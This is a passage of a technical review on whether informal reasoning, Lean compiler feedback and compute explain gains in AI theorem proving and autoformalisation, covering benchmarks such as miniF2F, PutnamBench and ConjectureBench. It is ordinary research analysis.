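Chung and colleagues found a larger effect of feedback with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Given 32 attempts per problem, the model solved 67.6% of miniF2F without tools and 97.1% when it could call Lean and search Mathlib. On 200 PutnamBench problems, it solved 13 without tools and 109 with them. No reported gain from adding thoughts is nearly as large. But an attempt with tools can be far longer than one without, and on the hardest problems the total reached 100 million tokens.

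*Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper by Gupta, Limperg and Ghai at Amazon, reports gains from feedback without any reward. The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, and about 120,000 finished proofs. They broke the longer proofs into stages, beginning with an outline full of `sorry`s and filling in a few claims at a time. They also made about 27,000 examples of fixing mistakes, nearly half of them by having a larger model insert errors into correct proofs. A model wrote the reasoning between stages after the fact, as GPT-4 had done for Lean-STaR.

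After training on whole proofs alone, the model solved 38.9% of miniF2F in up to eight turns and rarely recovered from a failed first turn. Adding the staged proofs and error-fixing examples to its training raised the score to 50.4%. It reached 58.6% when the model saw only its latest attempt and Lean's response instead of the full history. Four separate runs of eight turns solved 68.9%, far more than the same model solved in 32 independent attempts.

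The advantage of feedback in this comparison probably does not come from extra text. Gupta and colleagues note that the model writes its longest reasoning in the first turn, when it plans. The four runs with feedback need only four such plans, while 32 independent attempts need 32, so the runs with feedback probably wrote less, although they read more input.

Compiler feedback does little for a model that hasn't been trained to use it. Gupta and colleagues also gave Lean's errors to DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had been trained mainly on single attempts, and it often replied with incoherent text. In their one comparison of the reasoning itself, a version trained with long reasoning before the first outline did better than one trained with short reasoning, but they give no figures.

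Error messages seem to help most with small mistakes. Yuan and colleagues gave two models Lean's error messages for up to three turns, keeping the total number of attempts fixed. Both models improved, mainly by repairing syntax. The remaining failures more often involved misapplied theorems or goals the models could not prove. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which can also search Mathlib and inspect files, solved 21 problems that GPT-5.4 had missed on its own, but only seven of its proofs used chains of three or more intermediate results.

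Harder failures may need feedback in words as well as from Lean. When the prover in Goedel-Architect fails to prove a lemma, it has to write down what it tried, what went wrong and how to fix it. One such lemma, from a 1985 Putnam problem, stated that a polynomial with leading term x⁵ and five distinct integer roots must have more than two non-zero coefficients. The prover ran out of budget on low-level rewriting, but its report set out the right argument. A polynomial with at most two non-zero coefficients would be x⁵ or x⁵ + axᵏ, and each possible k rules out five distinct roots for a different reason. The next blueprint had a lemma for each case, and the prover proved them all. Chung and colleagues do not test the system without these reports.

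### What a larger budget buys

Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*, a July 2026 announcement, shows how much computation alone can change a score. Mistral AI trained the model in two settings. In one, the model submits proofs and revises them using Lean's errors. In the other, it works like a programmer, editing files, running commands and inspecting goals. The company then tested the model on PutnamBench's 672 problems, with eight attempts at each, and varied the number of tokens allowed per attempt.

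| Tokens per attempt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

The model and its training are the same in every row. Any method that makes a prover write more, such as thinking before each step, could therefore help it solve more problems even if the content of the extra text doesn't matter. Mistral AI reports no run with thinking switched off.

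The way the tokens are spent also matters. On the FormalMATH problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 48.0% by writing Lean code alone in 32 attempts, and 100 times as many attempts raised that only to 50.4%. Those attempts were independent, so none could use the errors from earlier ones. Within one long attempt, Leanstral can use its earlier errors and partial proofs. The computation explanation is strongest for provers that work this way and much weaker for provers that start over each time. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, for example, did better with written plans, using about a thirtieth as many tokens as it did without them.

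### Old comparisons on saturated benchmarks

By the end of 2026, neither of the two main proving benchmarks, miniF2F and PutnamBench, can separate the best systems. Leanstral 1.5 solves all of miniF2F. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced PutnamBench on the Lean community's chat forum in July 2024, the methods tested in Lean had solved one of its 640 problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system solved all 672 problems in August 2026, at an average cost of about $74 each. The company had reported solving 637 in December 2025.

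Two methods that both score 100% can't be ranked by score, so the compute they use has become the more useful measure. Chung and colleagues, for example, plot the share of problems solved against the tokens used per problem. The earlier results for thoughts and plans mostly come from provers that failed on a large part of miniF2F. Thoughts and plans did help those provers, but a prover that can solve every problem may only get faster by reasoning in words, or may not benefit at all.

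Errors in the benchmarks also make small differences hard to interpret. During the Aleph run, the system found 28 PutnamBench statements, about 4% of the total, that did not match the original English problems. The benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections. Several of the gaps researchers attributed to prose are smaller than 4%.

Old competition problems have another weakness, since a model may have seen their solutions in training. Chung and colleagues therefore tested their system on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after their models' training data ended. It solved three of the six problems, each with a prose proof from Gemini. There are now harder public tests too, such as lean-eval, a leaderboard of difficult formalisation problems that Lean hosts. Axiom's prover led it in September 2026 with 264 problems solved.

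### An experiment to separate words from computation

A fair test would train two copies of one base model on the same proofs, one with the reasoning included and one with it removed. The second copy needs its own training because a model that has always reasoned before writing Lean may do badly without reasoning simply from unfamiliarity with the format.

Both copies would then use the same Lean checker, receive the same error messages and get the same number of tokens per problem. The copy without thoughts would use the tokens it saved for further revisions in a single continuous attempt, because independent retries add little.

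A third copy would write or receive thoughts of the usual length but with the wrong content, such as thoughts shuffled between problems. If it matched the first copy, the benefit would come from the extra computation. If the first copy beat both others, the content of the words would matter. Shuffled thoughts might mislead a model, so a fourth copy with neutral filler would be useful. The problems would have to be hard enough that no copy solved nearly all of them, and each copy would need several runs.

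Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The two modes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can be compared by tokens, but they were trained differently. The HERMES ablation without the proving model suggests that the checker matters more than the words, but HERMES solves problems in prose rather than writing Lean proofs. *MechMath* (2026) compares its method of isolating the errors in a failed proof with two baselines, under a fixed limit of 128 model calls. Isolating the errors worked better than one of the baselines, which discards the proof and starts again. But the test covered only four Putnam problems, and a limit on calls doesn't equalise the amount of text, since one call can produce a few lines or many pages.

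## Whether informal reasoning improves translation into Lean

In the tests of provers, the theorem was already in Lean and the compiler could check whatever the model wrote. Autoformalisation starts from mathematics in prose, and a person or a model has to judge whether the translation preserves the meaning. Reasoning in words therefore has a clearer purpose in autoformalisation than in proving.

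Translating a statement into Lean produces a theorem that ends in `sorry`, while translating a proof also produces the tactics that replace it. Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful proof translation. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) treats the proof as easy to evaluate once the statement is right, because the proof assistant can check it. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) also require the Lean proof to follow the strategy of the original, including its intermediate lemmas. They would reject a Lean proof that tries every case if the original used a different strategy, even though it would meet the survey's standard.

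### What the scores measure and what they miss

The easiest score to compute is the compile rate, the share of outputs that Lean accepts, but it can be far higher than the share that are faithful. *ReForm* reports that on PutnamBench, a version of the formaliser Goedel-V1 wrote statements that compiled for 62.1% of the problems, but a language model acting as judge accepted only 9.3% as faithful.

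Such a judge compares the Lean with the prose, either directly or through a back-translation. *ReForm* tested seven judges on 859 translations labelled by experts, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right about 85.8% of them. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on 500 translations, half of them wrong. GPT-4o accepted 60% of the wrong ones and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 17%. Among models without special training, every one that reasons at length before answering rejected at least 65% of the wrong translations, and none of the others rejected more than 62%. The models differ in many other ways, but this is a first sign that reasoning in words helps with comparing meanings.

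Another way to score a translation is to test whether it is provably equivalent to a reference statement. Plain logical equivalence does not work for this because any two provable theorems imply each other, so 1 + 1 = 2 would count as equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. The usual test, BEq, therefore allows only a few tactics and requires the proof of each statement to use the other. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) allows just one tactic, `exact?`, which searches for a single fact that closes the goal. On 320 statements, using a 20-billion-parameter prover instead found only three more matches and took four times as long.

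Either version rejects a faithful translation if the equivalence is hard to prove. A faithful translation also fails if the reference statement it is compared with is wrong. *ReForm* reports errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet.

Human audits are the most trustworthy check, but they are small and the auditors disagree. In *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), experts graded 60 translations, and their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

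Lean's kernel can help check a translation when the text is a single reasoning step known to be true or false. If the step is false and Lean proves its translation, the translation has changed the meaning. *FaithformBench* uses the kernel to detect such translations and, according to Jana and colleagues, found that translators often silently repair flawed steps. The method can't detect a translation that turns one true claim into a different true claim.

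The usual score for a proof is whether its Lean code compiles without `sorry`, given a fixed statement. Jana and colleagues do not score whether the Lean proof follows the original argument, because they know of no reliable way to check this.

### Reasoning before the statement

Wu and colleagues argue that a formaliser needs to know how Lean expresses each concept and to understand the problem. One of their examples asks for the lowest cost of buying at least 550 doughnuts, which are sold only by the dozen at $7.49 a dozen. The answer is $344.54, for 46 dozen.

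Claude 4 reasoned its way to the right number but then called a Lean function that does not exist. Kimina-Autoformalizer, the translation model that Numina built for its prover, wrote a statement in which n is a multiple of 12, n is at least 550 and the cost is n × 7.49. That charges the price of a dozen for every doughnut. StepFun-Formalizer wrote a statement equivalent to this one:

```lean
theorem doughnuts :
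    IsLeast {x : ℝ | ∃ n : ℕ, x = n * 7.49 ∧ 12 * n ≥ 550} 344.54 := by
  sorry
```

Here n is the number of dozens. The model had first worked out in prose that each pack costs $7.49 and that the cost is a real number, while n is a natural number.

Wu and colleagues built one training set for each ability. To teach Lean, they had Kimina-Autoformalizer translate about 256,000 problems, 16 times each. For each problem, they kept the versions that compiled, grouped equivalent statements and took one from the largest group. DeepSeek-V3 then removed trivial or contradictory statements, leaving about 183,000 pairs of prose and Lean.

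The reasoning set is much smaller, about 5,800 problems whose Lean statements people had written or checked. Most came from FormalMATH. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given both the problem and the finished statement and wrote out how to get from one to the other. Following a template, it restated the problem, set out its logical structure, chose a Lean type for each object, looked for likely type problems and matched each concept to its Lean form. The prompt told it not to discuss how to prove the statement. Like GPT-4 when it wrote thoughts for Lean-STaR, Claude had the outcome before it wrote the reasoning.

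The team fine-tuned distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, on both sets. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding each output that matched the reference under BEq.

With one attempt per problem, the 32-billion-parameter StepFun-Formalizer matched the reference on 40.5% of the 425 FormalMATH problems and 26.7% of ProverBench, a set of 174 school and undergraduate problems. Kimina-Autoformalizer, which translates without reasoning first, scored 35.1% and 13.3%. On CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems that often describe real-world situations, StepFun-Formalizer scored 6.9%, below Claude 4 (9.7%) and OpenAI's o3-pro (9.0%).

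The ablation used the 7-billion-parameter model and the two benchmarks least like its training data. Each score is the share of problems on which at least one attempt matched the reference.

| Training data | ProverBench, 1 attempt | 16 attempts | CombiBench, 1 attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets | 25.1% | 37.9% | 5.2% | 11.0% |
| Without the Lean set | 24.5% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 10.0% |
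| Without the reasoning set | 21.8% | 25.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Reasoning copied from Claude 4 instead | 21.8% | 33.3% | 4.8% | 10.0% |

Removing the reasoning set reduced successes on ProverBench by about six problems at one attempt and 22 at sixteen. Removing the much larger Lean set reduced them by about one. Lean-STaR's thoughts also had little effect on a single attempt and a larger effect over many, which suggests that in translation too the reasoning mainly makes the attempts more varied. LeanFormalizer, an older family of formalisers, fits the pattern. On FormalMATH, its chain-of-thought version scored 13.5% against 18.9% for a plain version at one attempt, but 29.9% against 23.3% at sixteen.

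The kind of reasoning also mattered. In the last row, Wu and colleagues trained a model on Claude 4's reasoning from its correct translations. Much of that reasoning was about solving the problem, and this model did worse than the one trained on the template. Keeping only the correct translations may also have left fewer and easier examples.

The ablation probably overstates what the reasoning contributes, because removing the reasoning set also removes the stage of fine-tuning on human-checked Lean statements. The ablated model still trained on the same 5,800 problems during reinforcement learning, but it was never fine-tuned to imitate the reference statements. Fine-tuning a model on the same problems and reference statements, without the reasoning, would have separated the two effects.

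### Checking the statement after writing it

A formaliser can also reason after it translates. In one continuous output, *ReForm* writes a Lean statement, criticises it in prose and revises it, repeating the last two steps until it finds no fault. Lean does not run during this loop. In reinforcement learning, the model received one reward if the final statement compiled and a judge called it faithful, and a separate reward for each accurate critique. Its developers feared that without the second reward, the model would approve statements without properly checking them.

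They also trained a version that writes the statement once, using the same data. Each score is the share of statements that compiled and were accepted by the judge, Qwen3-235B, a large open model. All four models have 8 billion parameters.

| Model | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no self-check | 82.7% | 59.1% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Self-check, no reinforcement learning | 85.2% | 62.3% | 49.4% | 30.0% |
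| Self-check, no reward for critiques | 87.7% | 65.6% | 52.1% | 40.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 65.6% | 57.3% | 46.7% |

The self-check helped most on the hardest problems. Comparing the first two rows gives the most cautious estimate of its value, because reinforcement learning adds a benefit of its own. By that estimate, the self-check adds about three points on the two easier benchmarks and nearly nine on PutnamBench. The 13-point gain on AIME is only four more problems out of 30.

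Self-checking also makes responses longer. They grew from about 2,300 to 4,800 tokens during reinforcement learning. The team did not test whether the one-pass model would do as well if it used the same number of tokens on several attempts.

Qwen3-235B had also judged the critiques during training, so the model may have learned to produce translations that Qwen3-235B accepts even when they are wrong. A second judge gave similar results, but it had supplied the reward for the final statements. The best evidence against this concern is a human audit, in which reviewers accepted 86.1% of the full method's translations on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, close to the judge's figures. The audit did not cover PutnamBench or AIME, where the gains were largest.

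Peng and colleagues left Kimina-Autoformalizer unchanged and trained a separate critic model on expert-annotated examples to explain in prose whether a statement matches the problem. Human checkers read the translations of 50 competition problems. They found 19 correct after a single pass, 27 when translation was repeated until the code compiled, and 42 when it was repeated until the critic also approved.

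The 42 probably come from problems on which the critic eventually approved something. In a separate sample of 500 problems, it accepted the first attempt on 12.6% and at least one of the first 200 attempts on 52.8%. The critic is a strict filter and can't supply a good translation if Kimina-Autoformalizer never writes one.

Wu and colleagues mention another formaliser, Mathesis, which was trained with reinforcement learning but, like Kimina-Autoformalizer, translates without reasoning first. Neither has a version with reasoning for comparison.

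### Training on compiler feedback

Lu and colleagues' 2024 work is a useful baseline because its improvements came from examples and Lean's messages rather than added reasoning. They took theorems from Mathlib, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write prose versions, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate the prose back into Lean.

The model had to translate both the statement and its proof, although the goal was only to translate the statement. A mistranslated statement can compile with `sorry` in place of a proof, but a proof of the original theorem will often fail to prove it. In one example, the model did not convert a number to the right type, and the statement compiled but the proof did not. Lean reported where each attempt first failed, and these locations served as labels for a second model, which picked promising outputs for further training.

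Fine-tuning on examples helped far more than feedback. GPT-4o's translations compiled less than 6% of the time on each of three test sets. After fine-tuning on the Mathlib pairs, the small model's translations compiled 22% to 29% of the time, and feedback from Lean and the second model added three to seven percentage points.

Human experts then graded statements that compiled. They accepted 75% of those whose proof also compiled and 50% of the rest, so a proof that compiles is some evidence that the statement preserves the intended meaning. They accepted 80% of the statements from the feedback-trained model and 78% from the model without feedback, which is no real difference. These two figures do not fit the reported average of 62% for the whole sample. Feedback taught the model to write code that compiles, but there is no clear sign that it taught the model to preserve meaning.

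The compile rate also did not reveal the final model's weakness on real competition-style questions. Its output compiled about as often on these questions (26.9%) as on Mathlib theorems (27.4%), but among the statements that compiled, the experts accepted only 30% for the real questions, compared with 73% for the Mathlib theorems. The prose for the Mathlib theorems was derived from Lean, which makes it easier to translate back.

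### Translating a proof through its states

*Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* starts from a Lean statement and a prose proof. Its system, CoSProver, relies on the fact that prose proofs mostly list intermediate conclusions and leave the reader to see how each follows, whereas Lean proofs list tactics and show the intermediate states only when someone runs the code.

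One example is a proof that x⁵ is never equal to y² + 4 for integers x and y. The prose says that a fifth power leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 10 on division by 11, that y² + 4 leaves 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9, and that the two therefore can't be equal. The first sentence corresponds to a move between these two proof states:

```
x y : ℤ
⊢ x ^ 5 ≠ y ^ 2 + 4

x y : ℤ
h₀ : x ^ 5 % 11 = 0 ∨ x ^ 5 % 11 = 1 ∨ x ^ 5 % 11 = 10
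⊢ x ^ 5 ≠ y ^ 2 + 4
```

A model with 7 billion parameters takes the prose and writes the whole chain of states. The system then looks for tactics that lead from each state to the next. It tries standard ones such as `linarith` and `omega` first, and uses DeepSeek-R1 if they fail. When the tactics don't reach the intended state, DeepSeek-R1 is given the error and tries again. If that fails too, the system drops the remaining states and uses DeepSeek-R1 to finish the proof without them.

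To train the 7-billion-parameter model, the developers extracted states from existing Lean proofs and had GPT-4o write matching prose. Many Mathlib proofs are a single nested expression with no visible intermediate states, so the developers used Lean's internal record of how it processes each expression to recover the facts inside it.

The evaluation used 227 of miniF2F's 244 test problems. Calls are the maximum number of requests to DeepSeek-R1 per problem. The actual number was usually much lower because the average chain has about four states, and the limit allows for 15.

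| Set-up | Maximum calls | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tactics only | 0 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 writes the proof | 32 | 84 |
| The same, with Lean's errors | 32 | 113 |
| One chain of states | 450 | 115 |
| Ten chains | 4,500 | 133 |
| Twenty chains | 9,000 | 141 |
| Twenty chains, prose rewritten for Lean | 9,600 | 157 |

CoSProver solved 157 problems (69.2%), slightly more than earlier step-by-step provers that used hundreds of thousands of calls or more. But those provers were much smaller models and had no prose proof to work from.

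With Lean's error messages, DeepSeek-R1 solved 29 more problems at a budget of 32 calls. A single chain of states, with a larger budget, added two more. Going from one chain to twenty added 26 more, but it also multiplied the number of calls. DeepSeek-R1 solves more problems with more calls even without chains. In a separate run without error messages, it solved 80 problems with 32 calls and 104 with 192. No experiment tested it with error messages and thousands of calls but without chains, so how much the chains help at a fixed budget is unknown.

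The developers made one comparison at a matched budget, between translating the prose proof and ignoring it. With 32 calls, DeepSeek-R1 solved 79 problems when it translated the supplied proof in one go and 80 when it wrote its own. With 64 calls, it solved 88 when translating and 92 when writing its own. This agrees with Kung and colleagues' result when they gave Gemini correct prose proofs.

Rewriting the prose added 16 problems, but the resulting proofs may not be faithful translations. One problem asks for a proof that amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112 when a, m and c are natural numbers that add up to 12. The original prose uses the fact that the expression equals (a + 1)(m + 1)(c + 1) − 13, which is largest when the three numbers are equal. The rewritten version tells Lean to try every value from 0 to 12. Lean accepts the proof, but it no longer contains the original idea, so by the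 standard of Jana and colleagues it is correct but not a faithful translation.

### Research-level mathematics

Jana and colleagues tested 39 systems on 771 theorems that have prose proofs but no public Lean version. They took 700 from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, choosing the longest proofs in areas such as ring theory, logic and number theory. The other 71 come from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. Claude wrote the prose for the Mizar theorems from their formal code, so most of the input is probably more explicit than a research paper.

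Two frontier models judged each Lean statement. Each model compared the statement with the Mizar original or the textbook's text, and compared a back-translation with the prose. A statement passed only if all four comparisons succeeded. Every system had four attempts per theorem.

| System | Compiles | Statement right | Right, with a complete proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer, 7 billion parameters | 58.9% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
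| StepFun-Formalizer, 7 billion parameters | 16.7% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Leanstral 1.5 with Lean tools | 27.4% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Leanstral 1.5 in an evolved harness | 84.4% | 28.7% | 22.6% |
| AIProver | 94.8% | 39.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, one response | 89.4% | 23.1% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 92.2% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| The same, with AIProver as a helper | 100.0% | 79.8% | 79.8% |

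StepFun-Formalizer's statements compiled less than a third as often as Kimina-Autoformalizer's but were right slightly more often. Both models write only statements, which explains the zeros.

AIProver starts from Mistral AI's Leanstral 1.5 and changes the harness and the model in turn. The harness is the program that runs the model's tools and decides what the model sees next. A coding agent rewrites the harness, reads a record of which theorems failed and why, and keeps a new version if it scores higher. Reinforcement learning trains the model inside the current harness, with a reward that depends on whether the file compiles, whether Lean can prove the statement equivalent to a reference, and whether the proof is complete. The reward is 0.50 for an unfinished proof of the right theorem and 0.30 for a finished proof of the wrong one.

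The new harness raised the compile rate much more than it raised the number of correct statements with complete proofs. Training against the graded reward then produced the largest part of the improvement in complete results, from 22.6% to 36.7%. Claude Opus 5 also did much better when it could run Lean and revise its answer than when it answered once, though it used more computation.

The Leanstral, AIProver and Claude systems can all reason in words as they work, and none of the comparisons between them includes a version with that reasoning turned off. AIProver is evidence that feedback and training help on hard mathematics, but it does not test the role of informal reasoning.

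### How much of the gain comes from the words

Informal reasoning has a measurable effect on translating statements, and the effect seems to grow as problems become less familiar. Wu and colleagues tested majority voting, which needs no reasoning, by having Kimina-Autoformalizer write 16 translations and taking one from the largest group of equivalent ones. This raised its FormalMATH score from 35.1% to 45.9%, compared with 38.3% for a single reasoned attempt by the 7-billion-parameter StepFun-Formalizer. On ProverBench, which is less like the training data, voting reached only 17.2% and the single reasoned attempt 25.1%. The value of self-checking in *ReForm* also grew with difficulty. This suggests that a model can translate routine problems without reasoning but needs it for the others, although both reasoning methods also used more text than the versions without reasoning.

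For proofs, the controlled comparisons favour feedback from Lean over a supplied prose proof. CoSProver's base model solved 29 more problems when given Lean's error messages, with the number of calls unchanged, but no additional problems when given a prose proof. The chains of states may also help, but so do the extra calls that come with them.

Natural-language reasoning and feedback are harder to separate for statements than for proofs. Lean can report a type error, but only a reader can notice that n should be the number of dozens, not the number of doughnuts. The critic in *CriticLean* gives this second kind of feedback by reasoning in prose. It added 15 correct translations out of 50, compared with eight from the compiler.

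## Whether it helps a model find the answer it must formalise

To translate "What is the least value of x + 1/x when x is positive?" into Lean, a model must find the answer, 2, because the Lean statement includes it. Most benchmarks supply the answer. If the file already contains `abbrev least_value_answer : ℝ := 2`, the model only has to describe the set of values in Lean and use `IsLeast` to state that `least_value_answer` is its least element. It doesn't have to work out that x = 1 gives the smallest value, or even that a smallest value exists. A score on that task overstates how well the model would translate the question as a person would ask it.

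*Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to turn such a question into a Lean statement. The first writes the answer into the statement, so someone must already know it. The second defines the answer as `sorry`, which leaves it open, but then the prover has to edit the statement it is supposed to prove. The third claims only that some least value exists, which a prover can sometimes prove without working out the value.

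When nobody supplies the answer, a formaliser often makes one up without flagging it. On 300 competition problems, nearly all of them posed as questions, a one-step translation baseline put an unverified answer into the statement 70.9% of the time. Hirtz and colleagues' system, which splits the work into four stages and uses the "some value exists" form, cut this to 2.7%.

Guessing is harmless if the guess is right. Sivakumar and colleagues measured how often it is, and whether mixing prose with Lean improves it.

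### ConjectureBench, seen and unseen

Their test set, ConjectureBench, has 457 problems, each with a question in prose, a reference statement in Lean and a separate Lean definition of the answer. The team took 355 problems from PutnamBench and the other 102 from CombiBench, after splitting CombiBench's multi-part problems. Bespoke Labs has an unrelated collection of 14,865 open problems, also called *ConjectureBench*.

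Many of the original problems gave away the answer, so the team reworded them. For example, "Show that there are at least 1991 red points in the plane" became "What is the minimum number of red points in the plane?" The new version requires slightly more, because a minimum must be attainable as well as being a lower bound. Where no such rewording worked, the team changed "prove that" to "prove or disprove that", which makes the answer true or false. The final set has 178 numerical answers, 165 algebraic ones and 114 true-or-false ones.

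In the seen setting, the model gets the question and the correct answer in Lean, and has to write a statement that includes that answer. In the unseen setting, it gets only the question.

Sivakumar and colleagues score the answer in two ways, one of which is ConJudge, a language model that reads the generated statement, the correct answer and the reference statement, and decides whether the answer appears in the right role. If the answer is 2 and the only 2 in the statement is an exponent, ConJudge should reject it. They labelled 100 outputs by hand and tried four models as the judge, and the best agreed with the human labels on 83. By those labels, 35 of the 46 seen outputs contained the answer and 21 of the 54 unseen ones did, so the gap between the two settings does not depend on the judge.

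The other check, `equiv_rfl`, is for a separate task in which the model writes only the answer, with no theorem around it. Lean tries to prove that the model's answer equals the reference using the single tactic `rfl`, which succeeds only if the two sides are the same by definition. The check therefore rejects some correct answers, such as {4, 0} when the reference is the set {0, 4}, or 4/2 when the reference is the real number 2.

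### LEAN-FIRE stage by stage

LEAN-FIRE changes only the prompt. It involves no training, and Lean never runs while the model is working.

1. **Hints in prose.** A model reads the question and writes a short list of hints about how to state it. The hints name the objects, the assumptions and what the question asks for. They contain no Lean and no proof steps, and the method also forbids them to state the solution. Sivakumar and colleagues call this the chain of thought.
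2. **Hints in Lean.** A second call takes the finished list and adds a fragment of Lean to each hint where one fits. They call this the Lean-of-thought.
3. **The statement.** The model under test gets the question, the paired hints and five worked examples, and writes the Lean theorem.

GPT-4.1 wrote the best hints in a preliminary trial of five models, so it apparently wrote them for both models tested, itself and DeepSeek-V3.1.

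One hint might describe the values of x + 1/x for positive real x, paired with the set in braces from the theorem `least_value`. The next might explain that the question asks for the smallest of these values, paired with `IsLeast`. No hint would mention (x − 1)² or suggest trying x = 1, because the list covers only the steps before the search for the answer.

The five worked examples are Putnam problems that a mathematics instructor annotated. One asks for an odd prime factor of a₂₀₁₅, where a₀ = 1, a₁ = 2 and each later term is four times the previous term minus the one before that. The hints state the recurrence in prose and then in Lean, and explain what it means for a number to be odd, prime and a factor. The example then gives the answer, 181, without explaining how to find it. One way to find it is to compute the terms up to a₅, which is 362, or 2 × 181, and divides a₂₀₁₅ because 2015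 is an odd multiple of 5. Another example is about the total cost of jumping from 0 to 1 along the number line. Its hints define the set of reachable costs, but the answer, every number above 1/3 up to and including 1, is again given without explanation.

The examples show a model what an answer looks like in Lean and where it goes, but not how to find one. As printed, one example asks for the determinant of an n × n matrix, but the answer and theorem below it belong to the previous example, about the largest value of a sum of cosines. If the actual prompt had the same mistake, one of its five examples paired a question with the wrong answer.

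### How often the right answer appeared

The table gives the share of problems for which ConJudge found the correct answer in the statement, either in a single attempt or in at least one of ten.

| Model and prompt | Seen, 1 attempt | Unseen, 1 attempt | Seen, 10 attempts | Unseen, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain | 78.77% | 26.70% | 98.03% | 61.27% |
| GPT-4.1, LEAN-FIRE | 92.78% | 55.80% | 98.47% | 85.34% |
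| GPT-4.1, LEAN-FIRE without examples | 77.90% | 28.88% | 96.06% | 56.89% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, plain | 80.31% | 30.63% | 95.84% | 58.86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LEAN-FIRE | 81.40% | 44.64% | 97.81% | 71.55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LEAN-FIRE without examples | 74.62% | 35.01% | 96.72% | 56.86% |

Withholding the answer lowers GPT-4.1's score with LEAN-FIRE and one attempt from 92.78% to 55.80%, a drop of 169 problems. The drop is even larger with the plain prompt.

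Some of that loss may come from the wording of the prompt. In the unseen setting, the printed template still includes a sentence saying that a solution is already loaded in Lean, though no solution follows. The worked examples in that setting omit the definition of the answer but keep a theorem that refers to it as `conjecture`. If the team ran the template as printed, a model could copy the name without ever giving an answer. Its statement would then look much like the reference, and ConJudge might have accepted it.

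With one attempt, LEAN-FIRE raises the unseen scores by 29 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 14 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Most of the gain disappears without the worked examples. The hints alone raise GPT-4.1 from 26.70% to 28.88%, about ten problems, and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 30.63% to 35.01%, about twenty. With ten attempts, both models do worse with the hints alone than with the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 by about twenty problems.

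Sivakumar and colleagues also conclude that the examples "provide the primary benefit". They infer that conjecturing depends less on hidden reasoning ability than on having seen conjectures before, and they call for larger training datasets. The design fits a narrower reading better, that the examples can teach a model to put a definite answer in the statement instead of leaving a gap. Five examples can't teach it much about finding determinants or prime factors.

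The experiment did not test the plain prompt with the worked examples and no hints, so it is unclear whether the examples would have worked as well alone or whether they work by showing the model how to use the hints.

### From the right answer to the right statement

A statement can contain the correct answer and still fail to compile. For GPT-4.1 with LEAN-FIRE at one attempt, 255 of the 457 unseen statements contained the correct answer according to ConJudge, but only 128 compiled, so at least 127 of those 255 were not valid Lean.

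Sivakumar and colleagues also scored the whole statement by whether it compiled, by BEq+ (an equivalence test similar to BEq), and by back-translation. Each cell below gives the seen score, then the unseen score, for ten attempts.

| Model and prompt | Compiles | Equivalent under BEq+ | Same meaning, by back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain | 59.52 / 51.42% | 6.78 / 4.38% | 36.32 / 20.35% |
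| GPT-4.1, LEAN-FIRE | 50.98 / 43.76% | 6.56 / 3.06% | 43.33 / 22.76% |
| GPT-4.1, LEAN-FIRE without examples | 49.02 / 42.67% | 4.60 / 4.16% | 40.04 / 23.85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, plain | 61.71 / 54.49% | 6.78 / 5.47% | 35.67 / 24.95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LEAN-FIRE | 66.74 / 59.30% | 6.13 / 4.16% | 41.36 / 26.91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LEAN-FIRE without examples | 56.24 / 53.83% | 4.16 / 3.72% | 39.39 / 23.63% |

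Supplying the answer inflates the scores here too, most of all on meaning, where the plain GPT-4.1 prompt's score drops from 36.32% to 20.35% when the answer is withheld. But LEAN-FIRE's large advantage in conjecturing almost disappears. On the unseen problems, LEAN-FIRE gains about two points on meaning for each model and loses more than one point under BEq+.

The best evidence for the paired hints comes from tests with a single attempt. Without worked examples, the hints raised the share of GPT-4.1's unseen statements that compiled from 24.29% to 28.45% (19 more problems out of 457), the share with the right meaning from 3.50% to 5.69% (10 more), and the share equivalent under BEq+ from 0.22% to 2.41% (10 more). DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 29 problems on compiling, 5 on meaning and none under BEq+. These are small gains in translation, which is what the hints address.

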